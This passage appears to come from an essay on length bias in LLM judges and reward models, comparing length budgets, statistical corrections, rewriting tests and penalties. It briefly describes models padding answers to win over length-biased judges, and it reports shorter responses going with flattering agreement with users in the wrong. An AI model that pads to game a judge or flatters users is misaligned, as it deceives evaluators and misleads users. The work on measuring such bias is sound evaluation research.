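A fixed budget removes the gain from padding only for a model that would otherwise fill the space with useful content, because each word of filler then displaces a useful one. A model with less to say can still impress some judges by padding. On the filler pairs in *Judging the Judges*, where the longer answer was about 2.8 times as long, the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With Llama as the judge, a model with 100 words of useful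 content and a limit of 300 might therefore gain by padding its answer. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing a lower limit and testing the judge on similar pairs first.

With a budget, evaluators also don't need to estimate the size of the length effect, which varies considerably between tasks. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how the same judge ranked different answers to the same medical question. On one set of questions, doubling an answer's length went with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking. On a set of conversations, the gain was 1.66 places after two turns and 3.00 after six. The longer answers may have been better, so these figures don't measure bias alone. But a correction fitted to one of these tasks would be wrong for another.

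### Questions that need different lengths

Somebody has to choose a budget, which is the most obvious objection to using one, but a correction involves a similar, less visible choice. AlpacaEval's judge compared each answer with one from a baseline that averaged about 360 words, so the corrected win rates are based on comparisons with answers of roughly that length. Other models might have done better against a different baseline. An organiser who sets a budget has to state the length, and can base it on a real use, such as a message on a phone or a one-page brief.

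A single length for every question is harder to justify. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) note that people usually want detail when they ask for an explanation "like I'm five", but want a direct answer when they ask what makes garlic spicy. They tested whether reward models become less accurate when developers suppress the preference for length equally on all questions.

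One experiment compared how well an ordinary reward model and two that corrected for length predicted human choices in the WebGPT data. One of the corrected models was trained on data balanced for length, as in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues. The other, ODIN, was trained to score quality and length separately, and only its quality score was used.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors where people chose the longer answer | Errors where people chose the shorter answer |
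|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% |
| Adjusted to the question | 63.2% | 30% | 47% |

Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" groups by whether people had chosen the longer answer, not by the kind of question. Any method that weakens a preference for length will tend to make more errors in one group and fewer in the other, so the jump from 19% to about 45% is weak evidence of harm by itself. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence. It also appeared with two other base models and on two other datasets, ranging from 0.1 to 6.5 percentage points. However, if people's choices were themselves biased towards length, part of the fall may not be harmful, because it would come from no longer reproducing that bias.

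The last row of the table is Bu and colleagues' own method, which learns from each question how much length should count:

reward = quality score + weight for this question × length score

The correction that adapts to the question was more accurate than both uniform corrections on every dataset and base model. Compared with the ordinary reward model, it scored 1.0 point higher on WebGPT but 1.7 points lower on Stack with one base model, and it was slightly less accurate with the other two. Adapting the correction to the question therefore consistently reduced the accuracy lost to correction, but it did not consistently improve on using no correction.

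These results are about reward models, but the accuracy figures apply fairly well to evaluation, because an LLM judge also chooses between two answers. They are evidence against both uniform corrections and uniform budgets. AlpacaEval's correction, for example, treats a request for a single fact like a request for an essay.

Budgets can more easily vary by question. An organiser can allow 40 words for the question about garlic and 300 for an explanation of inflation, as long as every model gets the same limit on the same question. AlpacaEval-LI already sets a limit for each question, but it bases that limit on the length of a model's answer. It would be sounder to ask people who would use the answers how long those answers should be.

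### Rewriting answers to isolate length

Researchers can test the effect of length more directly by rewriting an answer so that only its length changes. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to change their length but not their meaning, for instance by adding or removing filler, and to change their content but not their length, such as by replacing a fact or removing a detail. A separate classifier checked whether the meaning had stayed the same or changed as intended.

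When a reward model prefers one answer to another, the researchers rewrite one of them at a different length and score the pair again. They call a pair length-biased if the preference reverses in more than half of these tests. In their data, 47.4% of 49,861 pairs were length-biased. They had kept only pairs in which the originally preferred answer was longer, so this percentage is not an estimate of how often length determines the preference in an ordinary comparison.

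They then trained new reward models on the rewrites, used them to train chat models, and tested those against Llama 2 7B on AlpacaEval.

| Reward model used in training | Average answer length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| ODIN | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Trained on rewrites | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

Both corrections roughly halved the length of the answers, but the win rate fell by more than half with ODIN and rose with the rewrites. Short answers therefore did not cause ODIN's poor result. The evidence that the new reward models judged content better is weak, though. On the first version of RewardBench, the original reward model averaged 48.6% accuracy and the one trained on rewrites averaged 50.6%. ODIN also did much less damage in Bu and colleagues' experiment, where the chat model trained with it won 28% of comparisons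 against the uncorrected one and lost 31%.

Rewrites can introduce errors of their own, because a language model told to change the length may also fix typos or alter the tone. Reber and colleagues addressed this by rewriting each answer twice. To measure the effect of length on a long answer, they have GPT-4o shorten it and then lengthen the shortened version again. They compare the rewards of these two rewrites instead of comparing either with the original:

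effect of length = reward(lengthened again) − reward(shortened)

If GPT-4o fixes typos every time, both rewrites are free of typos and the fix does not affect the difference in reward. This works only if the unintended changes are similar in both directions and add the same amount to the reward regardless of length. Reber and colleagues tested the method on a sentiment classifier for film reviews, whose output should not depend on length. When they selected reviews so that the positive ones were longer, an ordinary comparison of long and short reviews showed a large effect of length, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

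For several leading reward models, ordinary comparisons showed much larger length effects than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues concluded that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of ordinary comparisons. If so, a correction based on them subtracts too much. Their conclusion does not necessarily contradict the 47.4% from Kim and colleagues, who used a different reward model and selected pairs in which length was likely to matter.

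Reward models are evaluators, so these tests apply almost directly to LLM judges. An organiser could rewrite a sample of answers at other lengths and publish how often the judge changed its verdict. But rewriting cannot replace a budget, because it shows how length affects the judge's verdicts, not how well each model writes under a length limit.

### When a correction reverses the bias

A correction that is too strong can turn a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones. Ferrara and colleagues trained small and medium-sized models on human preferences from the MultiPref dataset, comparing ordinary DPO with R-DPO, a version that penalizes length. To detect reliance on length, they measured how accurately each model predicted new human choices when one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and subtracted its accuracy on the remaining pairs.

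With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the average answer length from 289 to 385 tokens, and the difference in accuracy was +0.126. With R-DPO, the average was only 311 tokens, but the difference became −0.040. An 8-billion-parameter model gave almost the same negative value. Ferrara and colleagues interpret the negative values as a preference for the shorter answer. The measure is indirect, but length alone would not have revealed the reversal, since R-DPO's answers were still slightly longer than before training.

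They had already reduced R-DPO's penalty to a quarter of its published strength. At full strength, answers fell to 138 tokens and the share with Markdown formatting rose above DPO's. Their own method, which estimates annotators' bias during training, removed only about half of the lengthening and brought the difference in accuracy close to zero. But since no one can infer the size of a shared bias from votes, they call the choice of how much length preference to keep normative.

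The size of the effect in this training experiment does not carry over to leaderboards. Training updates a model thousands of times in whatever direction the adjusted objective rewards, whereas a leaderboard correction only rescores existing answers. Developers who tune their models to a corrected leaderboard could still produce a similar effect, but more slowly.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that a correction closer to evaluation could also reverse the length bias. They applied post hoc reward calibration, which subtracts the average reward at each length, to five reward models. On AlpacaEval's questions, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers. But among answers to the same question, all four of the newer reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation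 was stronger than before the correction.

The two results are compatible because some of the overall correlation can come from differences between questions. Suppose essay questions receive 500-word answers with an average reward of 2, factual questions receive 50-word answers with an average reward of 1, and length doesn't affect the reward within either kind of question. The correction treats the difference in average reward as an effect of length, so it ranks a 400-word essay above an equally good 600-word one. AlpacaEval's regression is less prone to this error because it compares two answers to the same instruction and includes a term for difficulty.

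Lamparth and colleagues then used the corrected rewards to choose the best of several answers. The length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. A correction can therefore pass the usual test, a near-zero correlation between reward and length, and still lead to worse choices between answers.

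### Dense text and missing caveats

A tight limit may lead models to pack in facts and leave out the examples, transitions and caveats that help a reader. An LLM judge might not penalize this, since Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models give wordy responses lower scores.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for each token, and their experiment suggests what could be lost. The following results compare training with no penalty to training with their strongest penalty.

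| | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |

A model trained with a length penalty became more confident and less accurate on trivia, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower.

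They also found a link between length and flattery in eight models' responses to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. A correction that favours short answers could therefore also favour flattering ones, and a very tight budget could do the same if disagreeing politely takes more words.

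The training result suggests checking accuracy and hedging separately at each budget. It does not show that a model would lose knowledge when a prompt asks for 150 words, because the prompt does not change the model. DUC's assessors rated writing quality separately from content, and chat evaluators could do the same. If readability drops sharply between the 300-word and 100-word limits, the lower limit is probably too tight for the task.

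### Choosing a good length

Users also value a model that writes an appropriate amount without being told how much, and a fixed budget removes that choice. Models are still imperfect at this. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of unnecessary length, cites earlier evidence that models often use more words than they need even when told to be concise.

This is a sound objection to using budgets alone, but it applies equally to length corrections, which give no credit for brevity. The raw win rate reflects the model's choice of length, but some judges would reward the model for choosing a poor length.

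Evaluators can test this skill by comparing a model's answers with and without a length limit. Suppose a model writes 400 words without a limit, but readers who see both versions usually prefer the one it writes under a 150-word limit. The model then chose a poor length, and differences in ability between models cannot explain the result. The readers should have a real use for the answers, or the evaluator should measure how long they take to find what they need, as SUMMAC did.

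### Replacing the correction in practice

On a benchmark with a fixed list of questions, tests at several length budgets can replace the length correction as the main comparison. Running all 805 AlpacaEval instructions at three budgets would require 2,415 judgments per model, which is affordable with an LLM judge. With human judges, the organiser could randomly assign one of the three budgets to each question and use the same assignment for every model. Each budget would then have about 268 questions, and the margin of error on a win rate near 50% would be about 6 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for all 805 questions. Random assignment also keeps differences between models from affecting which questions get long answers.

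The organiser should publish the result at each budget, with violation rates and actual lengths, and add a test with no limit to show what users would ordinarily get. A single average would hide a case like that of models A and B, whose win rates of 30% and 70% would again average to 50%.

Public voting sites such as Arena can't easily make the same change. Their visitors may want anything from a word to a long report, so a hidden limit would spoil some conversations. The votes Arena has already collected also compare answers of unequal length. A statistical correction is still useful for these votes, provided the site also publishes the raw ranking and reports how often the two models' answers were close enough in length to compare.
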